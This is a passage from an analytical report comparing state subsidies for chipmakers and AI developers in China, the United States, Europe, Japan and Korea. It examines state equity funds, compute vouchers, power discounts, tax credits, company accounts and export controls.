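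Establishing which capital belongs to the state takes some work. A chart in *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective* (Sauvage and Steidl, 2022) traces part of the ownership of SMIC, Tsinghua Unigroup and a Beijing subsidiary of SMIC. The investors behind them include the finance ministry, the Beijing city government, China Mobile and China Tobacco.

Low returns aren't always a sign of subsidy. Chip factories take years to build and fill with orders. Sauvage and Steidl found that the four Chinese companies had expanded their assets while earning lower profit margins than the other 17. Cambricon made a loss in 2024 and a large profit in 2025. Under the formula, a state fund that held Cambricon shares in 2024 would have been subsidising the company, but so would every private shareholder. Tsinghua Unigroup is a better example of a bad investment. A state university owned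 51% of it at the time of the study (TechNode, 2019), and it defaulted on its bonds in 2020.

Averaging returns over many years makes it easier to distinguish patient investment from subsidy. In later work covering 2005 to 2019, the OECD found below-market returns at almost all government-invested chip companies, whichever benchmark it used. But the Big Fund began investing only in about the last five of those years, which is a short time to judge a new chip factory.

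### When a state stake isn't a subsidy

A state fund that buys a company's shares at the market price is not subsidizing the company, because the fund receives shares worth as much as the cash. If the fund buys existing shares from another investor, the company receives no cash. The OECD accepts that state ownership alone is not a subsidy. The best evidence of a fair price is that private investors bought the same shares on the same terms.

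Even that evidence has limits, because state money can raise the market price. Suppose an AI developer wants to raise 1 billion yuan by selling 10% of its shares. Private investors offer 600 million for 6%, and a city fund buys the remaining 4% for 400 million. They all pay the same price per share, but without the city the developer might have had to sell its shares for less or raise less money. This effect is negligible if the city's 400 million is a small part of a large market, but it could be large if state funds provide much of the capital available to Chinese AI companies.

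A state investment can include a subsidy even if it later makes a profit. In 2020, four funds linked to the city of Hefei and the province of Anhui rescued the loss-making electric carmaker Nio, and they have since reduced their holdings. Whether this was a subsidy depends on what a private investor would have paid in 2020. For example, a fund that pays 10 billion yuan for shares worth 6 billion at the time gives a subsidy of 4 billion, even if the shares later rise to 60 billion. The OECD's formula uses the returns made after the investment, so it might show no subsidy in this example.

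By the same reasoning, the benefit can be much smaller than the announced sum. If the Big Fund invested all 344 billion yuan of its third phase and earned four percentage points less than private investors would require, the benefit would be 13.8 billion yuan a year, or 4% of the announced amount. If it earned the full market return, the benefit by this measure would be zero. MAGIC's omission of equity is serious for chips and AI, but adding up the sizes of the funds would not correct it.

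### Compute and model vouchers

In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers, covering up to 30% of the rent for AI computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) reports that the city was allocating 1 billion yuan a year by March 2026. Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan a year and covers up to 50% of the rent, or 60% for start-ups, according to News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* lists similar schemes in Beijing, Chengdu, Ningbo, Henan and Shandong, and gives 80% as the highest share of rent covered.

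These percentages are generous, but the budgets are small. Shanghai's original 600 million yuan could support 2 billion yuan of rentals at the 30% rate. Zhipu alone spent 1.55 billion yuan on outside computing for research in 2024, and 30% of that would be 465 million, more than three quarters of the budget. Vouchers on this scale can help a small company substantially but can't pay for much of the training at the largest developers. Shanghai and Shenzhen together now budget about 1.5 billion yuan a year, roughly a ninth of the hypothetical annual benefit from the Big Fund. These budgets are upper limits, and actual spending depends on how many companies apply and qualify.

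A voucher appears in a company's accounts as a grant only if the city pays the company itself and not the data centre.

Many cities and provinces also issue model vouchers, which subsidise the use of AI models instead of computing power. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) explains that they can cover paid online access to a model or a licence. Suppose a company buys 1 million yuan of access with a 30% voucher. It pays 700,000 yuan, the city pays 300,000, and the developer records 1 million yuan of sales and no grant. The developer's subsidy intensity falls slightly because its revenue has risen, even though some of that revenue is public money.

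The vouchers apply only to models registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, so in practice they favour Chinese developers. Shanghai budgeted 300 million yuan for the vouchers in 2025. Beijing E-Town, a development zone with more than 800 AI companies, opened an online platform for model vouchers in July 2026 and plans to speed up its compute vouchers, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers*.

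In testimony to a US congressional committee, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. Subsidising users fits that aim. A count of subsidies to model developers would miss much of this support, because the first beneficiary is often a factory or a hospital.

### State-built data centres

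The state also builds computing capacity and connects it into a national network. Zhu (2025) reports in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* that ten provincial-level regions had linked their computing platforms to the national one by August 2025. They include Shanghai and Zhejiang, where demand is high, and Qinghai, which has plenty of renewable power.

A city's data centre subsidises its customers only if it charges them less than a private one would. Suppose it costs 1 billion yuan a year to run, including the cost of capital, and earns 600 million in rent, so the city loses 400 million. If the centre is full and charges 40% less than private competitors, its customers receive the 400 million as a discount. If it charges the market price but is 40% empty, they receive nothing and the city has wasted the money. Neither the customers' accounts nor the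 city's spending shows which of these happened.

Some of the spending has been wasted. In *China's AI industrial policy*, which summarises a report from the American research organisation RAND, Chan notes that some of the new data centres were poorly built. In the report, *Full Stack*, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) cover state support for everything from chips to applications. They expect industrial policy to speed up China's progress in AI, particularly through research, talent, subsidised computing and applications, but attribute most of the industry's growth to private companies. Their account supports the view that the state does far more for AI than grant figures suggest, but gives less support to the idea that all of this spending makes Chinese companies more competitive.

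### Discounts on electricity

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centres if they used domestic chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) links the discounts to higher electricity costs at companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips that September. The companies had complained to regulators that chips from Huawei, Cambricon and others cost more to run, according to Trivium China (2025).

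Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia discount electricity for AI companies that use China-made chips. The discount lowers the price to about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and local governments also offer cash incentives large enough to run a data centre for about a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*.

The invented example below shows how the data centre and the chipmaker can share the benefit. It assumes that domestic chips need 40% more power for the same work and that the discount is exactly half.

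| Chips | Power used all year | Price per kilowatt-hour | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 100 megawatts | 0.8 yuan | 701 million yuan |
| Domestic, full price | 140 megawatts | 0.8 yuan | 981 million yuan |
| Domestic, discounted | 140 megawatts | 0.4 yuan | 491 million yuan |

The discount is worth about 490 million yuan. Of this, 280 million covers the extra power the domestic chips use, and the data centre keeps the remaining 210 million. The 280 million effectively supports the chipmaker, which would otherwise have to lower its prices to compete with a more efficient chip. The chipmaker's accounts show only sales, while the data centre's show a lower power bill. Matsumoto and colleagues point out that outsiders can mistake a company with subsidised energy for a very efficient one.

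Cheap power isn't necessarily a subsidy, because parts of China have more wind and solar power than they can use, and a supplier may be better off selling it cheaply than wasting it. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) argues that Beijing wants data centres to absorb this surplus. But a surplus would explain a low price for every large customer, not why a data centre with domestic chips should pay as little as half what one with Nvidia chips pays. Because the discount depends on using domestic chips, it is one of the clearer cases of support that company accounts miss, and it resembles the subsidies tied to domestic goods that the WTO agreement bans. Its total value is unknown, since "up to half" is a maximum and applies to only some data centres.

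### Government contracts

Public customers can support a developer by paying too much or by buying something they don't need. Public-service customers provided 58 million yuan of Zhipu's revenue in 2024, almost a fifth of the total. If they paid 20% more than private customers would have, the extra would be 9.7 million yuan, equal to about a quarter of the grants Zhipu used that year. Nothing in Zhipu's accounts suggests that they overpaid, and governments also buy software because they need it.

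A contract at a fair price can still help a company if it comes with useful data. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined this in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), a study of Chinese facial-recognition companies. A company that works for the police can train its software on video from their surveillance cameras. The economists compared companies hired by police forces that had many cameras to companies whose contracts gave access to less data. Those with more data later released more commercial software. Both groups had won government work, so the money and prestige of a contract can't easily explain the difference.

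Although access to police video is valuable, firms aren't billed for it, so it doesn't appear in their accounts as a grant or an expense. But the finding may not apply to language models, because developers train them largely on text they can get without a government contract.

### Estimates for the whole economy

National estimates avoid some of these gaps because they can include land, state funds and companies that publish no accounts. *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, is the best-known early one. It estimates each kind of support separately, including direct subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and state investment funds, then totals them for China and for each of seven other economies. It puts Chinese spending in 2019 at 1.73% of GDP, or $248 billion. South Korea had the next-highest share of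 GDP, at less than half of China's. In dollars, China spent more than twice as much as the United States.

Later the same year Scott Kennedy, one of the report's three authors, changed some of the assumptions and arrived at 4.9% of GDP, or about $700 billion, as The Wire China reported. Both estimates are for 2019, but the new one is almost three times the old one. Much of the total depends on judgements about what counts as support and what the market price would have been.

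*Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), uses listed companies' accounts and China's land registry to estimate that industrial policy cost 4.4% of GDP in 2023. Cash subsidies made up 2.0 percentage points, tax benefits 1.5, cheap land 0.5 and cheap credit 0.4. The paper also estimates that these policies lower China's overall productivity by about 1.2% because they direct labour and capital to less productive uses.

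| Estimate | Year | What it covers | Chinese result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2019 | Whole economy, including state funds | 1.73% of GDP |
| Kennedy's revision | 2019 | The same, with different assumptions | 4.9% of GDP |
| IMF paper | 2023 | Whole economy, including land but not state equity | 4.4% of GDP |
| MAGIC | 2024 | Large manufacturers' grants, tax concessions and cheap loans | 3.1% of revenue |

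The last result is a share of revenue, while the others are shares of GDP, so they can't be compared directly even though the figures are similar. GDP measures the value that companies add, while revenue also includes what they pay for parts and materials. If a manufacturer buys parts for 80 million yuan and sells its products for 100 million, it adds 20 million to GDP. A subsidy of 3 million is then 3% of its revenue but 15% of its contribution to GDP. The national estimates also divide by all of GDP, including restaurants, schools and other activities that receive little industrial support.

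The IMF paper is relevant to the dispute about interest rates because it finds very large Chinese support without relying much on cheap loans. Cheap credit makes up less than a tenth of its total, but about two thirds of MAGIC's long-run estimate for Chinese firms. The samples and methods differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the OECD's loan estimate is wrong.

The paper estimates cash subsidies at 2 per cent of China's GDP, which was about 2.5 trillion yuan in 2023. That is roughly eleven times the 227.2 billion yuan that Zhu and Guo counted for all non-financial companies listed on the mainland in 2022, the peak year. Most of the estimate must therefore come from scaling up to include unlisted companies or from a broader definition of a cash subsidy. If unlisted companies receive less than the paper assumes, the total is too high.

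These national totals make it likely that Chinese support is much broader than MAGIC's three categories. However, they are of little use for measuring support to AI, because they cover the whole economy and two of the three totals predate most of the current AI programmes.

### Support that costs the government nothing

Some of the most valuable help may not involve public money. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, another RAND report (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), describes a shift from spending towards mandates as local budgets tighten. The ban on certain Nvidia chips, for example, cost the treasury nothing but pushed Chinese data centres towards domestic suppliers.

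A ban on foreign chips makes a domestic chipmaker look less subsidised. If it doubles the company's sales while grants stay the same, the company's subsidy intensity halves, although it now has more help from the state. The ban may explain a small part of Cambricon's 453% rise in revenue in 2025, but it came only in September, and American export controls had already made it harder for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's best chips. Neither company accounts nor government budgets record the value of a ban, which is the profit a company would have lost to foreign competitors without it.

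## Support for chips and AI in the United States, Europe, Japan and Korea

The United States, Japan, Korea and European countries use many of the same tools as China to support chips and AI, and much of the money is just as hard to find in company accounts. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) lists large chip packages, including $72 billion in Korea in 2021, $39 billion in the United States in 2022 and $5 billion in France in 2022. These announced sums include the full value of any loans, and governments may take many years to pay them out.

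### American grants and tax credits

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gives chipmakers two main subsidies. One is a grant, which each company negotiates with the Commerce Department and receives in stages as it builds a factory, installs equipment and starts making chips. The other is a tax credit for investment in American chip factories. The credit was originally 25% of the investment, and a July 2025 law raised it to 35% for factories and equipment that go into service after 2025. A chipmaker that owes too little tax to use the credit can claim it in cash.

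The credit has no fixed budget, so its cost depends on how much companies build. A chipmaker that spends $20 billion on a qualifying factory receives $7 billion at the new rate, compared with $5 billion at the old one. The increase also helps factories that companies had already started. Micron, the American memory-chip maker, began building a factory in Idaho in October 2023, when the rate was 25%, and expects its first output in the second half of 2027.

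Most of the grant money came too late to appear in MAGIC, which ends in 2024. Micron (2025) reports that it signed an agreement for up to $6.1 billion on 9 December 2024, more than three months after the end of its 2024 financial year. It signed another, for up to $275 million, in June 2025. At the end of August 2025, $5.2 billion of the American funding committed to Micron still depended on conditions it had yet to meet.

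The grants also come with conditions that make them worth somewhat less than their face value. The government can reclaim money if Micron misses an agreed completion date, and it restricts the company's share buybacks. If a project earns far more than expected, Micron may have to pay back up to 75% of its award.

### Micron's subsidies in its accounts

Micron's revenue was $37.4 billion in its 2025 financial year. The table shows several measures of its support from all governments.

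| Measure | Million dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in operating costs from incentives | 588 | 1.6% |
| Cash received towards factories and equipment | 2,010 | 5.4% |
| Incentives for the year's spending on factories and equipment | 3,110 | 8.3% |
| Savings from tax arrangements abroad, including in Singapore | 1,050 | 2.8% |
| Research tax credits | 208 | 0.6% |

The first three rows overlap because they measure much of the same support at different stages. Micron deducts grants and investment tax credits from the recorded cost of its factories. If it spends $1 billion on machines that last seven years and receives a $350 million credit, it records the machines at $650 million. Depreciation is then $93 million a year instead of $143 million, which lowers its costs by $50 million in each of the seven years. The credit appears on the income statement only as this lower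 depreciation, not as income.

A researcher looking for tax concessions would also check Micron's tax note, which lists the reasons its tax bill differs from the standard American rate. The note includes the research credits but not the investment credit, so an estimate based on the tax bill would miss the latter. Evidence of the investment credit is in the cash-flow statement, the balance sheet and a separate note on government incentives.

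Adding the two kinds of tax saving to the first row gives total support of $1.8 billion, or 4.9% of revenue. Adding them to the cash gives 8.7%, and adding them to the incentives for the year's spending gives 11.7%. The last figure is higher than the nearly 10% that the OECD found for Chinese chip companies in 2021 and 2022, but it comes from one company in a year of heavy construction, so it is weak evidence about American chipmakers in general. It may also be too high, because Micron owed $476 million in American tax on its foreign operations and might have owed less if it had paid more tax abroad. Still, it shows that an American chipmaker can now receive more support than the OECD's long-run averages suggest.

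Micron also has to judge how much of each grant it has earned. It spreads the grant over the expected cost of the whole project. If a $5 billion grant supports a $50 billion project, the company records 10 cents of grant for each dollar it spends. If the expected cost rises to $62.5 billion, it records 8 cents. Micron's auditor identified the accounting for these grants as an area of especially difficult judgement.

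State incentives made no visible difference in 2025. In a non-binding document, New York has offered Micron up to $5.5 billion over more than 20 years for four planned factories. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be $275 million a year, or 0.7% of Micron's 2025 revenue. But in August 2025 Micron was still waiting for approval to prepare the site.

Much of Micron's support comes from outside the United States. India's central government is paying 50% of the cost of a Micron assembly and testing plant, and the state of Gujarat is paying another 20%. Shortly after the financial year ended, Japan agreed to provide up to 500 billion yen, about $3.4 billion, to modernise Micron's factory in Hiroshima. In MAGIC, all of this would count as support for a North American firm. Millot and colleagues point out that a subsidy to a multinational may change where it invests but not how much. If Micron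 would otherwise have built the same capacity in Singapore, an American grant moves the factory without adding to the world's supply of memory chips.

### Why Micron and SMIC are hard to compare

In 2025, SMIC's reported subsidies equaled 2.3% of its revenue, while the reduction in Micron's operating costs equaled 1.6% of Micron's revenue. These figures do not show that SMIC receives about 50% more than Micron relative to its size.

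SMIC's ratio leaves out tax concessions and cheap loans. Micron's includes some of the benefit of its investment tax credits, but only for factories and equipment already in use. The incentives for Micron's unfinished Idaho factory will reduce depreciation only after production begins. SMIC has state shareholders, but neither ratio includes any benefit from state investment in shares.

The companies also operate in different markets. SMIC makes chips that other companies design, while Micron sells its own memory chips, whose prices can rise and fall steeply. Micron's revenue more than doubled between its 2023 and 2025 financial years. Micron (2026) then reported revenue of $41.5 billion in one quarter, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier. If incentives reduced its costs by the same amount as in an average quarter of 2025, they would equal less than 0.4% of that revenue. As at Cambricon, the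 AI chip boom can greatly reduce support as a share of a company's revenue even if the amount of support stays the same.

### The federal stake in Intel

In August 2025, Intel announced that the US government would invest $8.9 billion in its shares. The money came from earlier awards to Intel, made up of $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants that the government had not yet paid and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. A list of announcements that included both the original awards and the investment would count the $8.9 billion twice.

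The deal probably made Intel's support less generous. Intel had expected to receive the grants without giving up any shares, but under the deal the government would get about 433 million shares at $20.47 each. The government paid less than a private investor would have, since the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed that same week to buy Intel shares at $23. At that price, the government's shares were worth about $10 billion. In return, Intel received the $5.7 billion sooner and no longer had to meet many of the original conditions.

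The OECD's method for estimating below-market equity could still find a subsidy, because it measures the return on an investment, not the price. Intel lost $267 million in 2025. If private investors required a return of 9% and the government earned nothing on its $8.9 billion investment, the method would record a subsidy of about $800 million a year. Goldberg and colleagues object to judging such investments one company at a time, because a fund that invests in many companies may cover most of its losses with a few large gains.

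Intel (2025) called the transactions complex and said there was limited precedent for how to account for them. In its annual report, Intel (2026) reports $1.58 billion in cash from government incentives for factories and equipment in 2025, or 3.0% of revenue, down from $1.94 billion the year before. That figure excludes the $5.7 billion, which Intel recorded together with money from selling shares to private investors. The incentive figure alone could therefore mislead readers, because it fell in a year when Intel received far more federal money than before. Adding the $5.7 billion would raise the total to 13.8% of revenue, but would count the whole payment as a subsidy even though the government received shares for it.

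### Tax exemptions for data centres

American cloud companies receive much of their public support from states and cities. Many states exempt data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment, and some local governments also lower the centres' property tax. An exemption from a 6% sales tax saves a company $300 million on $5 billion of servers, and another $300 million if it replaces them five years later at the same cost.

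These exemptions can quickly cost far more than a state planned, because most have no annual limit. Virginia's legislative audit commission valued the state's exemption at $928 million for the 2023 financial year. Texas first expected its exemption to cost $130 million in 2025, but later raised the forecast to about $1 billion.

The amounts are large for a state budget but small relative to the companies' revenue. Even if Amazon had received the whole Virginia exemption, it would have saved less than 0.2% of its 2023 revenue of about $575 billion. Comparing the exemption with the cost of a data centre better shows how it might affect where a company builds.

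It is also debatable how much of the exemption is a subsidy. In countries with a value-added tax, including China, companies can usually reclaim the tax they pay on equipment. A sales tax exemption therefore gives an American data centre tax relief that its Chinese competitor normally already has. Counting the American exemption but not the Chinese refund would exaggerate American support. The exemption still favours data centres over American businesses that pay sales tax on their computers.

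### Japan and Korea

Japan's most ambitious project is Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make some of the world's most advanced chips in Hokkaido by 2027. By April 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to the company. That November it announced plans to raise the total to about 2.9 trillion yen by the 2027 financial year, partly by buying shares. These are commitments, and some of the money depends on later budgets.

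Subsidy intensity would be meaningless for Rapidus, which has had almost no revenue while it builds its factory. The company is also probably too small to be in MAGIC.

Japan also subsidises domestic computing. In April 2024 it approved up to 72.5 billion yen for five companies building AI computing services. Sakura Internet, a cloud company, could receive 50.1 billion yen of this, more than twice its annual revenue at the time. Unlike a sales tax exemption, a grant like this should appear in the company's accounts.

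Korea relies more on tax credits. In 2025 it raised the credit for large companies' investment in chip factories from 15% to 20%. A large company that invests 10 trillion won can deduct 2 trillion won from its tax. A company that owes no tax can't take the credit in cash, as it could in the United States, but it can use the credit in later years. A memory maker that builds a factory during a slump may therefore appear to receive little support until its profits recover.

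In December 2025 Korea also launched a fund of 150 trillion won for strategic industries, including about 30 trillion for AI. The government planned to provide or guarantee half the money and raise the rest from private investors over five years. The fund makes loans and buys shares, so the subsidy, as with China's Big Fund, could be a small fraction of the fund's total.

### The European Union

Most European chip subsidies come from national governments, but EU law generally requires the European Commission to approve them first as state aid. Approval allows a government to pay up to a set amount. In August 2024, the Commission approved 5 billion euros of German aid for a chip factory in Dresden. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC owns 70% of the company building the factory, so under the OECD's method this aid would count as support for a firm based in Taiwan.

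Some large European subsidies were promised but never paid. In 2023, Germany offered Intel almost 10 billion euros for two factories in Magdeburg, but Intel abandoned the project in July 2025. A database of announcements should remove the offer, while one based on company accounts would never have included it.

The EU supports AI mainly by building public computing capacity. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that give researchers and companies access to supercomputers, often free for small companies. It has also proposed much larger "gigafactories", with a planned fund of 20 billion euros. This help may appear in a start-up's accounts only as a low computing bill, as with subsidised computing in China.

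### How MAGIC would treat each kind of support

| Support | Would MAGIC count it? |
|---|---|
| Grants for chip factories | Yes, but most of the American money came after 2024 |
| American and Korean investment tax credits | Yes, as corporate income tax concessions, if researchers find them |
| Sales and property tax exemptions | No |
| Government shares in Intel and Rapidus | Not yet |
| Cheap loans from Korean state banks | Yes, for companies in the database |
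| Grants to Japanese cloud companies | No, because MAGIC leaves out the industry |
| Free use of European AI factories | No |

MAGIC's dollar figures for American chipmakers are likely to rise when it adds 2025 and later years. The change in subsidy intensity is harder to predict, because chip sales have also grown very quickly. If the OECD counts investment credits through lower depreciation, the increase would be spread over many years.

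### Why another study ranks countries differently

Goldberg and colleagues infer subsidies from chip prices rather than company accounts. They use a survey of what chip design companies paid foundries, such as TSMC and SMIC, for wafers from 2004 to 2019. Wafers are the silicon discs on which foundries make chips.

The economists first estimate how strongly buyers respond to price, which lets them separate a foundry's profit margin from its costs. They then explain the cost of a wafer with a formula that, in simplified form, is:

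Cost = country effect × technology × time × quality × wages × experience

Experience matters because foundries learn to make chips more cheaply as they produce more of them. The country effect is the remaining cost difference, which the economists interpret as a subsidy. If a wafer costs $1,000 to make in Taiwan and an equivalent one costs $934 in Korea after these adjustments, they attribute the $66 difference to Korean subsidies.

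| Location of foundries | Estimated cost compared with Taiwan |
|---|---|
| Japan | −6.8% |
| Korea | −6.6% |
| China | −6.3% |
| Singapore | −6.2% |
| Europe | −4.9% |
| United States | −4.3% |

China is close to the middle of this ranking, while the OECD finds that Chinese chip companies receive much more than others. The results differ mainly because the two studies measure different things. The model measures subsidies that lower the cost of producing each wafer. It doesn't cover research subsidies, and it may miss a grant that pays for a new factory without lowering that cost. MAGIC counts both kinds of grant, as well as tax concessions on company profits.

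The model counts a wafer from a TSMC factory in China as Chinese, while MAGIC treats TSMC as Taiwanese wherever it operates. The model also excludes memory chips, which are central to Korea's industry, and ends before most of the recent American, Japanese and European programmes began.

Using Taiwan as the baseline creates another problem, because its subsidies are set to zero even though the OECD's 2019 chip study identified it as a major source of support. If Taiwanese subsidies cut foundries' costs by 4%, the true Chinese figure would be about 10% instead of 6.3%. This would raise every country's estimate without changing the ranking.

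A more serious weakness, which the shipbuilding study shares, is that the model can count other cost advantages as subsidies. It could also miss some Chinese support. Chinese foundries charged less than the Taiwanese and Japanese leaders when they began making a given generation of chips. The model attributes part of this to knowledge that had spread from abroad, but the economists acknowledge that they can't rule out subsidies for the early stage of production.

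The ranking changed considerably between versions of the paper. In the 2024 original by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, the largest estimates were for Japan, Malaysia and Singapore. China's estimate was close to zero, and American foundries had higher costs than Taiwanese ones. The 2026 revision no longer includes Malaysia, and China has risen to third. The top four countries are now less than one percentage point apart, so their order deserves little weight.

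The paper's other evidence comes from announced policies. It estimates that between 2010 and 2022 Korea committed $51 to chips for every $1,000 of its average annual GDP, and China $42. Without the $72 billion package of 2021, though, Korea's figure would fall to about $4. The Chinese figure relies partly on a market research firm's estimates of provincial spending, and the economists don't know how the firm produced them. These figures are good evidence that other countries also give chipmakers large subsidies, but weak evidence that China's support is no greater than theirs relative to GDP.

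## What subsidy comparisons say about competition in AI

A country can give its companies the largest subsidies and still trail in AI. Some argue that state support is still giving China a lasting advantage because it pays for domestic chips, makes computing cheap and speeds up adoption. Others argue that private capital and access to the best chips matter far more, so the subsidy gap is weak evidence of who leads.

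### The case for a lasting Chinese advantage

China has built the power supply that AI needs. Dan Wang writes in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that this capacity could help China narrow the gap in AI.

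Chinese chipmakers have also taken much of their home market from Nvidia. Chan, citing the market researcher IDC, puts domestic chips at 41% of AI chip sales in China in 2025, with Huawei making about half of those sales. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market. Chinese manufacturers now aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years.

Adoption is the third strength. Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download, adapt and run them. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) reports that four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese in August 2026. Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in March, up from around 100 billion at the start of 2024. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) adds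 that China has dozens of strong developers, compared with three leaders in the United States.

Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025), in *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, found that within China's AI industry, chips receive the heaviest state support and model developers receive much less direct help. Developers have benefited more from a home market closed to the leading Western chatbots, which costs the government nothing. The popularity of Chinese open models is therefore weak evidence that subsidies are effective.

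### Private capital and computing capacity

American companies spend far more. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. By October their plans totaled as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune. The Alibaba figures below come from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, a report on the company's results, and the Tencent figure comes from BOFIT. The dollar amounts use the exchange rate in Alibaba's results.

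| Companies | Period | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2026, planned | Up to $740 billion |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | 67.8 billion yuan ($10.1 billion) |
| Alibaba | July to September 2026 | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) |
| Tencent | April to June 2026 | 53 billion yuan ($7.9 billion) |

From April to June, Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $18 billion. The four American companies plan to spend an average of $185 billion a quarter, about ten times as much. Some of the American spending is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the Chinese total leaves out ByteDance, which doesn't publish such accounts. But the research firm Rhodium Group, quoted by BOFIT, also found a ratio of about ten to one for data-centre investment in 2025.

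Even within China, private money can far exceed subsidy programmes for AI developers. In August 2026 Alibaba sold new shares for 80 billion Hong Kong dollars, all of it meant for AI. That is more than 40 times what Shanghai and Shenzhen together budget for compute vouchers in a year.

Chinese companies also get less computing power for their money. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that American export controls make computing about 60% more expensive for them, and reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. If Chinese companies would pay American prices without the controls, American companies' purchases provide about 6.4 times as much computing power (4 × 1.6). Wang puts total American capacity at about seven times China's.

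The two countries are much closer in data-centre power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) projects that the United States will have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and China more than 24, a ratio of 2.3 or less. These figures include ordinary data centres, so they don't measure AI capacity. Still, they suggest that China has a greater shortage of good chips than of buildings or electricity.

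Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, illustrates the shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which chips Huawei had probably installed. They estimate that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined closely are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

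To close a gap like this, China could find the money more easily than the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of the site at $6.4 billion, so 14 such sites, enough to match Colossus 2, would cost about $90 billion, slightly less than the three phases of China's Big Fund have raised. But the sites would also need almost 1.6 million Huawei chips, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will make only 1.5 million AI chips in all of 2026.

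### Export controls as a rival explanation

Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, making a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the performance. They blame export controls, which stop Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC from buying the machines that print the densest chips. Memory is also a constraint. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei, though the ratio should fall to 11 in 2028.

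Export controls make it hard to judge what subsidies have achieved, because they also help Chinese chipmakers at home. Suppose Chinese companies sell 10 billion yuan of AI chips in China and Nvidia sells 90 billion. If controls cut Nvidia's sales to 15 billion, the Chinese share rises from 10% to 40%, even though Chinese companies sell no more chips than before. Their actual sales have grown fast, as Cambricon's accounts show, but some of their customers had no better chip to buy, and Beijing has told companies to avoid certain Nvidia products. The 41% market share therefore can't show how well subsidised chips would do in open competition.

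The controls also affect how much a subsidy can buy. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that a cluster for training models would cost about 20% more with Nvidia's B30A, a weaker chip designed for China, than with its leading B300, and 50% more with the older Hopper chips. To match a $5 billion American cluster, a Chinese developer would need another $1 billion with the B30A or $2.5 billion with Hopper chips, which the state could pay. Such a payment wouldn't fix the shortage facing a developer that can't get Nvidia chips at all. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

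Chinese developers do get some restricted chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached China despite the restrictions. Developers also rent chips abroad, but since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. On the same day, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that the company might lower its long-term targets and total investment because of changing rules on computing. Alibaba may be unable to get enough chips for the expansion it could finance.

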